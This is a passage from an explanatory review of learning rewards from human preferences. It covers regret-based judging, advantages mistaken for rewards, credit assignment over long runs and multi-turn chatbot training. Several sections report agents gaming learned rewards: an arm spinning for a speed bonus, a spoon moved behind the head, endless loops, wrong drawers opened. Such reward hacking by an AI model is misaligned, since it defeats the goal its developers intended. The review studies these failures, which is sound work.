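A person judging by regret has to know what the best actions would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible when people have little expertise, and Assmus and colleagues make it their main objection to the regret formula. In SP3O, judges only have to estimate how the policy they are watching would continue.

These accounts differ when the agent's current policy is poor. Suppose a robot ends a clip one step from a door, but its current policy usually walks past doors. The clip is excellent by regret, because a perfect policy would go through the door on the next step. A judge who expects the robot to keep following its current policy would rate the clip lower. Assmus and colleagues used only synthetic labels for their robots, so their results don't show which account describes people better.

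The delivery game provides a partial answer to the objection. Its designers made bad moves easy to spot but the best move hard to work out from most positions, and regret still fitted people's answers better than partial return did. People apparently don't need to find the best policy to tell roughly whether the van's prospects got better or worse. But the clips were three moves long and the participants had learned the value of everything on the map, so the result may not carry over to tasks where people have to guess what will matter hundreds of steps later.

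### Treating an advantage as a reward

Most systems still use the partial-return formula. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens if such a system learns from people who judge by regret instead.

Both formulas add up one number per step and compare the totals. The network learns the numbers that best fit people's answers, but the data don't show whether those numbers are rewards. They approach the true reward if people judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage if people judge by regret. In the second case, the standard method still treats the numbers as rewards and trains an agent to maximise their sum.

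This sounds like a serious mistake, but with an exact advantage function it does no harm. In every situation, the best action scores 0 and all worse actions score less. The agent can never collect more than 0 in total, and it collects exactly 0 by taking the best action every time. The best achievable total from any situation is therefore 0. The value of an action is its own score plus γ times the best total from the next situation:

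$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The highest-value actions are the same as under the true reward, so the set of optimal policies doesn't change. The discount factor γ multiplies zero, so it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The agent also doesn't need to plan ahead, because each action's score already includes everything that follows from it. In the grid example, a step towards the goal scores 0, a step into a wall −1 and a step away from the goal −2. The agent can choose correctly from these scores without knowing how far away the goal is.

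If reward models learned exact advantages, which are an extreme case of reward shaping, long tasks would be no harder for the agent than short ones, because the people comparing clips would already have taken later consequences into account. On 100 random grids, Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm learned faster from an advantage function, itself learned from 100,000 synthetic comparisons, than from the true reward.

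This may help explain why human labels beat synthetic ones on the Ant robot in 2017 and beat the true reward in Enduro. It can't explain why 1,400 synthetic labels beat the true reward on the simulated robots, because the program that produced those labels added up the true reward in each clip.

The argument also makes sense of how developers usually train chatbots, which is to maximise the score of the current response alone, even though that response can affect later turns. This amounts to a discount factor of 0 across turns, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for future reward, so the best response is the one with the highest score. Knox and colleagues base this reading on evidence that regret fits people's preferences better, but that evidence comes from a grid game rather than from conversations.

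### Small errors and endless loops

A trained network only approximates the advantage, so the best action may score slightly more or less than 0. This doesn't matter for an agent that takes the highest-scoring action, as long as the network ranks the actions correctly. But the standard method trains the agent to maximise the sum of future scores, and small errors add up over a long horizon.

Suppose a robot gets a reward only for reaching a door and is not penalized for delay. Walking around a small loop of floor tiles doesn't reduce the reward it can still get, so each move in the loop has an advantage of 0. If the network scores each of these moves, and each move that leads to the door, at +0.05, the robot is rewarded for every step until the run ends. At γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, while ten moves to the door are worth less than 0.5, so the robot learns not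 to reach the door. At γ = 0.999, when the robot looks about 1,000 steps ahead instead of 100, circling is worth 50.

An error of −0.05 has the opposite effect, which is a problem in tasks that should continue indefinitely. If a walking robot gets −0.05 for every good step, walking forever is worth −5 at γ = 0.99, so a fall that scores −3 and ends the run would be the better choice.

Small errors do less harm when delay is heavily penalized. On the grid where each step has a reward of −1, moving away from the goal and back again has a total advantage of −2 over two steps, so the errors would have to add more than 1 per step on average to make the total positive.

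Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters with 1,080 training runs on 90 very small grids, using synthetic labels based on regret. In each run they compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action with one that maximised the sum of scores. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of them, the difference matched what would be expected from the loop with the highest total score. If that total was positive, the agent that maximised the sum never finished, and if it was negative, that agent always did. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible. The problem was therefore uncommon on these grids, and it sometimes helped, because a bias towards finishing is useful in a task where finishing is right. However, the researchers could not say in advance which way the bias would go.

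### A constant that comparisons don't reveal

A larger error of the same kind can arise even if people do judge by partial return, because comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. This constant doesn't change the best policy when all runs have the same length, but when the agent can end a run, the constant affects whether ending it is worthwhile.

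Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal five steps away. Walking there gives a total of −5, while wandering for 1,000 steps gives −1,000. If the learned reward is too high by 2 at every step, each step gives +1 instead. Walking to the goal then gives 5 and wandering gives 1,000, so the agent avoids the goal. No number of additional comparisons between equally long clips would correct this error.

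By convention, developers usually rescale the learned reward to an average of zero, limit its range or penalise large values. Each of these conventions can unintentionally favour long or short runs. Many researchers also force all runs to the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly because the partial-return formula gives poor results when run lengths vary.

To fix this, they propose including clips that continue past the end of a run, with the reward after the end fixed at zero. In a three-step clip, for example, the van may arrive after one move, leaving two empty steps. An added constant counts once in this clip but three times in a clip where the van keeps driving, so people's choices between such clips show how large the constant should be.

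In the delivery game, the reward learned with the partial-return formula from human comparisons led to near-optimal driving when clips with early endings were included. When Knox and colleagues left these clips out, the driving scored −12.7, on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. The regret formula scored 0.999 without them, because adding a constant to the reward changes every clip's regret if it changes the best actions.

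The remedy corrects less of the problem when the network has learned advantages. On 30 random grids, the remedy moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0, especially with many comparisons, but not all the way, and a bias for or against ending the run often remained. The remedy also assumes that people see the time after the run ends as worth nothing. Someone who thinks the van could start another delivery may disagree.

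Knox and colleagues considered a more direct correction, subtracting the highest score in each situation from all the scores there so that the best action always gets 0. This removed the differences between the two kinds of agent on all 90 small grids. They still advise against it, because it could change which policies are best if people judge by partial return. They argue that if developers are sure people judge by regret, the agent should simply take the highest-scoring action.

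### Teaching raters to follow a formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge clips so that their choices would fit a given formula. In each of their main experiments, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and left a control group alone. Most of the comparisons again came from the delivery game.

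In one experiment, each clip appeared with its partial return or regret written next to it. This shows how far people can be influenced, but it can't be done in real use because nobody knows the true reward. In another experiment, people learned to work out the partial return or regret themselves and practised with feedback. In a variant, they learned this in the delivery game and then compared clips from a space game with different rewards. The simplest experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

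The table gives the share of answers that matched each formula, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers steered towards that formula.

| Method | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
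| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Each group had about 40 people when the researchers showed participants the number, and nine or ten in the other experiments. All four shifts towards partial return were statistically significant, but only the first two shifts towards regret were. People who learned to judge by regret in one game may have been too tired to apply it in another. They found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return, and they rated themselves worse at working out the quantity they had been taught.

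Agreement with regret also had less room to improve, since the control groups already agreed with regret more often than with partial return in all four experiments. People in the training experiment rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, averaging 6.3 out of 7 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

These results support the earlier finding that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, but they are weaker evidence that people compare each action with the best one. In every experiment except the one that showed the number, both clips in a pair started from the same position, so the value of that position cancelled out. Someone who added up the reward and considered how promising the final position looked would have given the same answers as someone who judged by regret.

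A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. In the control group, the version of regret that counts luck matched 67.8% of answers, and the version based on the decision matched 65.9%. With ten people in the group, that difference is too small to show which version they used. Changing the question did not significantly affect how well the answers matched the intended version.

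Christiano and colleagues (2017) told their labellers to judge only what a clip showed. This instruction is close to the question about immediate outcomes, which raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. Their labellers may therefore have judged more by partial return than people without instructions would.

Steering people usually improved the learned rewards, but training them to judge by partial return did not. With the standard formula, answers from people trained this way produced near-optimal driving less often than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the unknown constant. They had generated the clips from random moves, and too few pairs contained the early endings that reveal the constant. The results improved when they added 50 synthetic comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early. Without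 these additions, the standard formula worked better with answers from people trained to judge by regret, possibly because the function learned from those answers was an advantage function.

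## Finding which steps of a long trajectory earned the preference

People give one answer about a whole stretch of behaviour, whether they judge it by partial return or by regret. From that answer, the reward model has to work out which steps made a long trajectory better or worse. This problem is called credit assignment.

Take a robot that lays a table in 500 steps, and a person who prefers this run to another one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts this answer with 95% probability if the preferred run's total is 3 points higher. If every step of the other run scores 0, the model can reach that total in many ways:

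- 0.006 for each of the 500 steps
- 3 for the step in which the cup lands in its place
- 3 for the last step, in which the arm pulls back
- 10 for one step and −7 for another

All four rewards fit the person's answer equally well, but agents trained on them learn different things. An agent that maximises the second reward learns to place cups, while one that maximises the third learns only to pull its arm back.

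More comparisons rule out some of these rewards. If a run in which the arm pulls back from an empty table loses its comparison, the third reward no longer fits. But if the arm pulls back right after the cup lands in every good run, and in no bad one, comparisons can't show how much each event contributed to the preference. The network also tends to give similar images similar scores, which narrows the possibilities. The way it divides reward among the steps then depends on its design as well as on what people preferred.

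### Scores learned on clips and used on single steps

*PAWS*, which updates a policy from whole clips, addresses a mismatch in the usual procedure. The reward network's loss depends only on its scores summed over each clip, but the agent is then trained on the scores of individual steps, which the loss does not constrain separately.

PAWS learns an advantage function from comparisons, on the assumption that people judge by regret, and then uses that function only in sums. It works offline, from a fixed set of recorded clips, and trains the policy to imitate them with more weight on the better ones. The policy π maximises

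$$\sum_{\tau}\;\sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in\tau}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right)\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad A(\tau)=\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here A(τ) is the total score of clip τ, and log π is the log-probability that the policy takes the recorded action. Every action in a clip gets the same weight, which depends on the clip's total score. With λ = 1, a clip that scores 2 gets a weight of 7.4 and a clip that scores 0 gets a weight of 1. A smaller λ concentrates the training on fewer clips. The researchers set λ automatically so that roughly 10% of the data carried most of the weight in the robot-arm tasks and 30% in the walking tasks.

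The benefit of weighting by clip is clearest when the network has given the score to the wrong step. Suppose a good clip of 64 steps has a total score of 2, and the network assigns all of it to one unimportant step. If each step is weighted by its own score, that step gets a weight of 7.4 and the other 63 get 1, as if they came from a mediocre clip. Weighting by the clip's total gives all 64 steps a weight of 7.4.

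The main tests used ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pushing in a peg. The recorded clips came from four policies that ranged from poor to expert. The labels were synthetic, generated by a program that preferred the clip whose actions the best of these policies was more likely to take. With 500 comparisons, PAWS succeeded in 78% of attempts on average, compared with 63% to 67% when the same advantage function weighted single steps. With 50 comparisons, PAWS succeeded in 51% to 52% of attempts, and single-step weighting in 40% to 44%.

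The researchers also varied the clip length while keeping the amount of data about the same. The two kinds of weighting are identical for one-step clips. The results of single-step weighting dropped sharply as clips grew to about 16 steps and stayed low for longer clips, while those of clip weighting changed much less. This fits the explanation that there are more ways to divide the score of a longer clip.

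PAWS had a smaller lead over existing methods. The best of them, Preference Transformer, reached 73.5% with 500 comparisons and 50.1% with 50, where it nearly matched PAWS. Ten people who weren't authors also labelled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks. In the door-opening task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded in 82% and 86% of attempts, and the best rival method in 77%. In the button-pressing task, they reached 56% to 57% and the best rival 55%, a difference well within the margin of error. The human labels weren't used to compare clip weights with step weights, so the evidence for the mismatch is all synthetic.

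PAWS largely avoids credit assignment. If a clip contains one good move and one blunder, the policy learns to imitate both equally. This weakness did not show in the recorded data because each clip came from a single policy and was fairly consistent in quality. The researchers expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions alternate at random. Rewards predicted a few steps early or late also do more damage in this comparison than in the 2017 method, where the agent adds up predicted rewards over many later steps before it changes an action's probability.

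### Asking people in what respect one run is better

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to get more information from each pair of runs. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of two complete robot runs and asked for a separate judgement on each of several criteria, such as speed, hygiene or how well the robot placed the cup.

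Some runs are easier to compare in one respect than overall. In a task where a robot moves toast from a tray to a plate, one run may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while the other uses the spatula but drops the toast. It's unclear which run is better overall, but obvious which is cleaner. For this task, people named the respects in their own words, using 41 different labels. They gave over 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of runs, or about five per pair. Each judgement took a little over half as long as a single overall one, because people watched the videos once for all five. This implies that a pair took about 2.7 times as long as it would with one overall judgement.

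The reward model is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It receives the name of a respect and the camera images up to a given moment, and scores that moment. The scores add up to a total for the run, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the totals separately for each respect. This helps show which moments earned the reward, because whether a run wins on "placement of the cup" depends mostly on the moments when the robot handles the cup. Over many pairs, scores at other moments don't help to predict which run wins.

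Torne and colleagues illustrated this with a run in which the robot set a table. The scores for each item changed around when the robot placed it. A reward model trained on plain better-or-worse labels instead produced a large spike near the end of the run, when the robot wasn't completing any major part of the task. An agent that maximised this reward step by step would learn to reproduce whatever happened at the spike. This is a single example, and Torne and colleagues did not measure how often such spikes occur.

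Their policy doesn't use the step-by-step scores. It learns to imitate recorded runs, good and bad, and the instructions for each run include its total score in every respect. For the toast, the instructions might include a speed score of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1, in standard deviations from the average run. After training, an operator asks for high scores, and the policy produces the kind of behaviour that earned them. The success rates below therefore show that several totals per run teach a policy more than one total does, but they don't show that the reward has to be assigned to the right steps.

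The table gives success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method and task. The second method used the same kind of policy with a single overall preference, and the last imitated demonstrations and successful runs without any preferences.

| Task | Several respects | Single preference | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
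| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

Having more labels doesn't fully explain the difference. For the single-preference method, people compared many more pairs, including 1,492 for the toast task, to match the other method's number of judgements. Matching the number was impractical for the shorts task, but people still spent longer on its 1,336 single labels than on the labels for the other method.

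The cube task exaggerates the advantage, because the robot has to put the cube in whichever of three bowls the operator names, and a single score can't represent that choice. Without the cube task, the averages are 73% and 39%. In a simulated task of putting two objects away in the right order, the gap was only five points (84% against 79%), smaller than the standard errors. The researchers also fixed the list of respects to compare in advance for every real task except the toast. Most of the evidence therefore supports asking several questions about each pair, and only the toast task tests letting people choose the questions.

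### Preferences that run in a circle

Judging on several criteria at once can also produce preferences that no reward function fits. For example, a robot might have three ways to walk. Gait A is the tallest, second fastest and least stable. Gait B is the fastest, second most stable and lowest. Gait C is the most stable, second tallest and slowest. A person who prefers whichever gait wins on two of the three criteria will prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. A reward model would have to score B above A, C above B, and A above C, which is impossible. The same can happen when a group votes, even if each member's preferences are consistent.

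Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, therefore dropped the single score. In what they call a Markov decision contest, a function M compares two moments, each consisting of a situation and an action. It is positive if the first is better, negative if the second is better, and zero if neither is. One policy beats another if a random moment from its behaviour is, on average, preferred to a random moment from the other's. In symbols, let z be a random moment from the behaviour of policy π, and z′ a random moment from that of a rival policy π′. With E for the average over such pairs, π is optimal if

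$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(z,z')\big]\ge 0$$

for every rival policy π′. In other words, no rival beats it on average. With circular preferences, the best policy usually mixes behaviours, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time.

Colaço Carr and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions on the environment, an optimal policy always exists that looks only at the current situation and needs no memory of earlier steps. Their algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, finds such a policy by repeating three operations:

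1. It runs the current policy and collects moments from its behaviour.
2. It scores each moment by comparing it with the others in the collection, and adds up the scores that follow each action.
3. It makes actions with high totals more likely.

Suppose tall beats fast, fast beats stable and stable beats tall, and each win counts 1 and each loss −1. If a policy is stable 50% of the time, tall 30% and fast 20%, a fast moment scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, a stable one 0.1 and a tall one −0.3. The algorithm therefore shifts the policy towards fast moments. As these become common, tall moments start to score better, because they beat fast ones. The individual policies may keep cycling, but their average approaches one third of each. The guaranteed limit on the average's distance from the optimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repetitions, so halving the limit takes four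 times as many repetitions.

This method assigns credit to each moment separately. Its main competitor, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO, unrelated to SP3O), receives one preference signal at the end of a run and gives every step the same average score. Colaço Carr and colleagues compared the two on 13 simulated control tasks. Runs lasted 2,048 steps by default, though some ended early. Eleven were standard tasks with a known reward, and two had circular preferences. All the preferences were synthetic.

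On the eleven standard tasks, Hedged Policy Iteration learned significantly faster than SPPO on six and more slowly on one. A variant that limits the size of each update was faster on seven and slower on one. Both were faster on the two circular tasks. The results were similar when the algorithms first had to learn the preferences from 100,000 synthetic comparisons per task, about 18 times as many as people gave for each Atari game in 2017.

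A further test supports the credit explanation. Colaço Carr and colleagues changed SPPO to average the scores over shorter and shorter stretches instead of the whole run, and in most environments the agent did better as the stretches got shorter. This also means that Hedged Policy Iteration did better partly because it had more detailed information. In the main tests, a program supplied it with comparisons between any two moments, which is more than a person can provide by watching two runs and picking one.

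### Conversations in which each reply is treated as the last

Language models face the same problem when a task takes many turns. Most preference training methods were built for single replies. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these methods assume a reward directly follows each action, whereas the outcome of many long tasks is known only at the end.

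A common shortcut is to treat everything before the final reply as a fixed prompt and train only that reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) explains that the earlier turns come from a dataset during training, but in use the model writes the earlier replies itself, so it faces conversations unlike those it trained on. The model also never learns how to write an early reply that makes later ones better.

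Another approach is to reward each reply as if the conversation ended there. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this makes models passive. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without specifying several details. One reply guesses the details and gives a complete program, while another asks about them. An AI judge rated the program as more helpful, although it was wrong. When the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored the whole conversation, the question scored much higher because the user's answer led to correct code.

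CollabLLM trains on such scores. For each possible reply, a language model simulating the user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score combines task success with an AI judge's rating of the interaction, and subtracts a penalty for length. Training used no human labels. In simulated document editing, this reward worked better than three rewards based only on the immediate reply, including one that used the same score without simulating later turns.

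Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. This is good evidence that people like the result, but weaker evidence that looking ahead helps, because the other two assistants had no extra training.

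*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) also rewards a reply for its simulated effect on later turns, and found that looking two turns ahead worked best. Looking only one turn ahead missed delayed effects on the user, while looking more than two ahead added noise from later replies. The method used simulated users and a computed reward, with no human comparisons.

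These results are relevant to the idea that developers can safely maximise the score of the current reply because people's judgements already take the future into account. The helpfulness judge in CollabLLM didn't take the future into account for the word-splitting request. But the judge was a language model, so this example doesn't show whether people would have made the same mistake.

### One verdict for many turns

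Comparing complete conversations or agent runs lets the judge take the outcome into account. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) developed algorithms for this kind of comparison. As with the 500-step robot run, though, the comparison doesn't show which steps earned the preference. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model, encourages every action in the winning run equally, whatever it contributed. A useless search in a successful run is therefore treated as a good one.

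*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover each turn's contribution from comparisons of whole runs. The agent has at most ten rounds to write a Python function with a simulated colleague, who knows the intended solution and answers questions. Ten hidden tests then check the code, and a program compares two runs by their test results. A second language model, the critic, learns to score each turn from these comparisons. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on the sum of each run's scores, as is done for clips. To train the agent, the researchers sample 16 replies at each turn, rank them with the critic and apply DPO to replies from the top and bottom halves.

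The agent passed all ten tests on 40.4% of the tasks, compared with 34.4% for DPO on whole runs and 22.4% without training. In a web-design task, where a program compared an image of the finished page with the intended design, the agent's win rate against GPT-4o was 48.2%, compared with 42.8% for DPO.

The critic received the correct solution as part of its input, which a reward model usually doesn't. When Zhou and colleagues removed the solution, success on the programming task fell to 31.2%, below DPO on whole runs. Splitting one verdict into turn-by-turn scores therefore helped only when the critic had other information about which turns were on the right track, and this information won't exist for tasks without a reference solution. The critic also needed a lot of data. With 3,000 training samples, the method did worse than DPO.

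User reactions are another source of information about individual steps. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats the user's next message as evidence about the agent's last step, since the user may approve it, reject it or correct a misunderstanding. Adding this signal to the reward for the final outcome raised average scores across nine task areas by 5.91 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 10.22 for a 14-billion-parameter model. The method doesn't use labellers' comparisons, but developers could collect the same signal from ordinary chatbot conversations.

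### Labels for turns and for whole conversations

Few datasets contain the judgements needed to train a reward model on long conversations. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that standard preference data consist mostly of single replies, or of conversations that differ only in the final turn. A reward model trained on such data learns little about whether an assistant contradicts itself or forgets an earlier request. Human comparisons of long conversations are expensive, so Li and colleagues generated 31,000 pairs automatically. In each pair, one simulated assistant answered normally, and the other received altered instructions that made its replies worse at every turn.

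They trained a reward model on these pairs and about 73,000 ordinary ones, then used it to choose the best of several replies at each of three turns. An AI judge preferred these conversations to those produced using a reward model trained without the extra pairs. But the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated the pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the outcome, so the reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences as much as what makes a good conversation.

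Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *InterMT*, collected human ratings of both individual turns and whole conversations. AI systems produced conversations that mixed text and images, and people rated turns on four criteria and whole conversations on five, producing 32,459 sets of annotations. Models trained to predict these preferences did better on single turns than on whole conversations. But models trained on whole conversations predicted turn-level preferences more easily than models trained on single turns predicted conversation-level preferences. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people's overall preferences being more stable than their reactions to a single reply.

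The results are also a reason to be cautious about replacing people with AI judges on long tasks, because AI judges agreed with people on about 60% of turn-level judgements and on markedly fewer judgements of whole conversations. Chen and colleagues tested how well models predict human judgements but did not train a chatbot on the result, so we don't know whether turn-level labels from people would also produce better conversations.

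## Failures when the intended goal is simple

Learned rewards also fail on short, uncomplicated tasks. A goal is simple here if one sentence can state it and one measurement can check it. For example, "move the tip of the arm to the target" can be checked by measuring the distance between the tip and the target. Even thousands of comparisons are often not enough to learn a reward for this goal, because other measurements agree with the intended one in all the clips, and an agent that maximises the learned reward ends up in situations where they disagree.

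### Measurements that agree on every clip

Suppose a robot has to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The intended reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. If the spoon starts 30 cm in front of the mouth and stops at it in every recorded run, −d and −|d| are always equal. Both rewards then predict every comparison equally well, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart. They differ only once the spoon passes the mouth. At 20 cm behind it, −|d| is −20 and −d is +20. A network may well learn −d, because it is the simpler function.

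The false measurement doesn't have to match the true one so closely. Suppose the better runs happened to be slightly faster, and the reward model learned to subtract the distance to the target and add 0.1 times the speed. If speeds in the recorded runs stay below 3, the speed term adds less than 0.3 per step and rarely changes which run scores higher. But an agent that reaches a speed of 100 earns 10 per step from that term, far more than it loses by staying one unit away from the target.

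Held-out comparisons reveal neither mistake, since they come from the same kind of runs as the training data.

### Three robot tasks with high test accuracy

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of such failures. The researchers use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well but produces bad behaviour when an agent maximises it.

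The experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers replaced a share of an expert agent's actions, from none to all, with random ones, which gave 324 runs of varying quality. A program compared every pair of runs by true reward, producing 52,326 synthetic comparisons. The labels contained no mistakes, and the reward model's inputs included all the information needed to calculate the true reward. Another 60 runs provided 1,770 comparisons for testing.

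The researchers then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

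An agent can also fail because its training didn't maximise the reward. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the failing agent and the good one. The failing agent scored higher in Reacher (45.0 to 3.4), Feeding (277 to 124) and Itch Scratching (16.6 to 10.3). Training had therefore maximised the learned reward, but that reward didn't match the intended goal.

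The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target. But speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the model had also learned a small bonus for speed. The arm spun far faster than in any recorded run, which made the bonus large enough to outweigh everything else.

In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. The spoon had approached from the front in most of the recorded runs, and the reward model had learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The scratching robot made the same mistake with the itchy spot. Its reward model also put too much weight on the movement of two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the spot without scratching it.

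The 52,326 comparisons all come from the same 324 runs, so they contain less information than that many independent comparisons would. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 0.06 to 0.44 and then to 0.60. In Reacher, success rose only from 0.04 to 0.10, and in Itch Scratching it stayed close to zero.

### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and missing information

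The Reacher reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses, but the reward model also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs, the agent did much better, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. The same step didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

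Agents did far worse when their reward models were trained on imperfect labels, even though these models were at least as accurate on the test comparisons as one trained on perfect labels. One simulated labeller sampled its answers from the Bradley–Terry probabilities and so was wrong in just under 3% of comparisons. Another skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse agent than one with 98.5%. The result for skipped pairs conflicts with the *B-Pref* tests, where skipping did little harm.

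The researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, first on the recorded runs and then on the trained agent's behaviour, to see where the errors lay. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the recorded runs (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the agent's behaviour (0.164 against 0.130). Checking only the recorded runs would therefore have led to picking the wrong reward model.

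Hidden information reduced success the most. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon neatly to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 0.04. An agent with the same limited view reached 0.99 when it trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needs to observe the food. With all the information, the learned reward led to a success rate of 0.97 in this test, compared with 0.60 in the main one, so the Feeding failure evidently depends on details of the set-up.

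The goal of Itch Scratching is simple to state but harder to compute. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. More data, a larger network and perfect labels didn't help. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added one input showing whether a scratch had just happened.

A simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, was the exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward scored the good agent far above the other (816 against 191), and Tien and colleagues attributed the remaining poor performance to the agent's training. A linear reward suits this task because faster is always better and there is no target to overshoot.

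These experiments used small networks, lists of numbers instead of images, and synthetic labels. They show that misidentification can happen under favorable conditions, but not how often it happens in practice.

### Training that raises success and failure together

More recent tests used reward models that judge camera images. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues told a robot to open the middle one of several drawers. They first taught it the task by imitation, then fine-tuned it with Robometer, a general reward model for robots that learns from comparisons of robot runs. The paper that introduced it, *Robometer* (2026), had reported that another reward model, RoboReward, often gave full marks when a robot in a cluttered scene handled something other than the target bowl.

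Before fine-tuning, the robot opened the middle drawer, as intended, in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it opened the upper drawer further instead. Fine-tuning on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. The same training with a coded signal from the simulator, which reported whether the middle drawer was open, raised the success rate by 13.9 points. It raised wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. RoboReward had much the same effect as Robometer.

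A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Checking the reward model's accuracy wouldn't have helped much either. If we pick one successful and one failed run at random, Robometer scores the successful one higher 85% of the time. But if the robot opened the wrong drawer in the failed run, this drops to 54%, which is close to chance. The overall figure is high because the robot achieves little in most failed runs, and Robometer scores those below successful runs about 91% of the time.

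Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises reward but penalises departures from the initial policy, the best policy makes each run τ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π₀ is the initial policy, r(τ) is the score of the run, and a smaller β lets training move further from π₀. Suppose 17% of runs succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve little. If the first two kinds score 0.7, the rest score 0.2 and β is 0.5, training changes the shares to 30%, 25% and 45%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace runs that achieve little. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common without scoring higher than successes, as long as they score higher than the runs they replace.

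This suggests a check that developers can run before training. They let the initial policy act, score its runs and see whether any kind of failure scores above the runs it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this check on a task of stacking one cube and not another, and predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies in which they tried it. However, someone first has to recognise and label the kind of failure, which is easy with a wrong drawer and harder with a spinning arm that no initial policy has produced.

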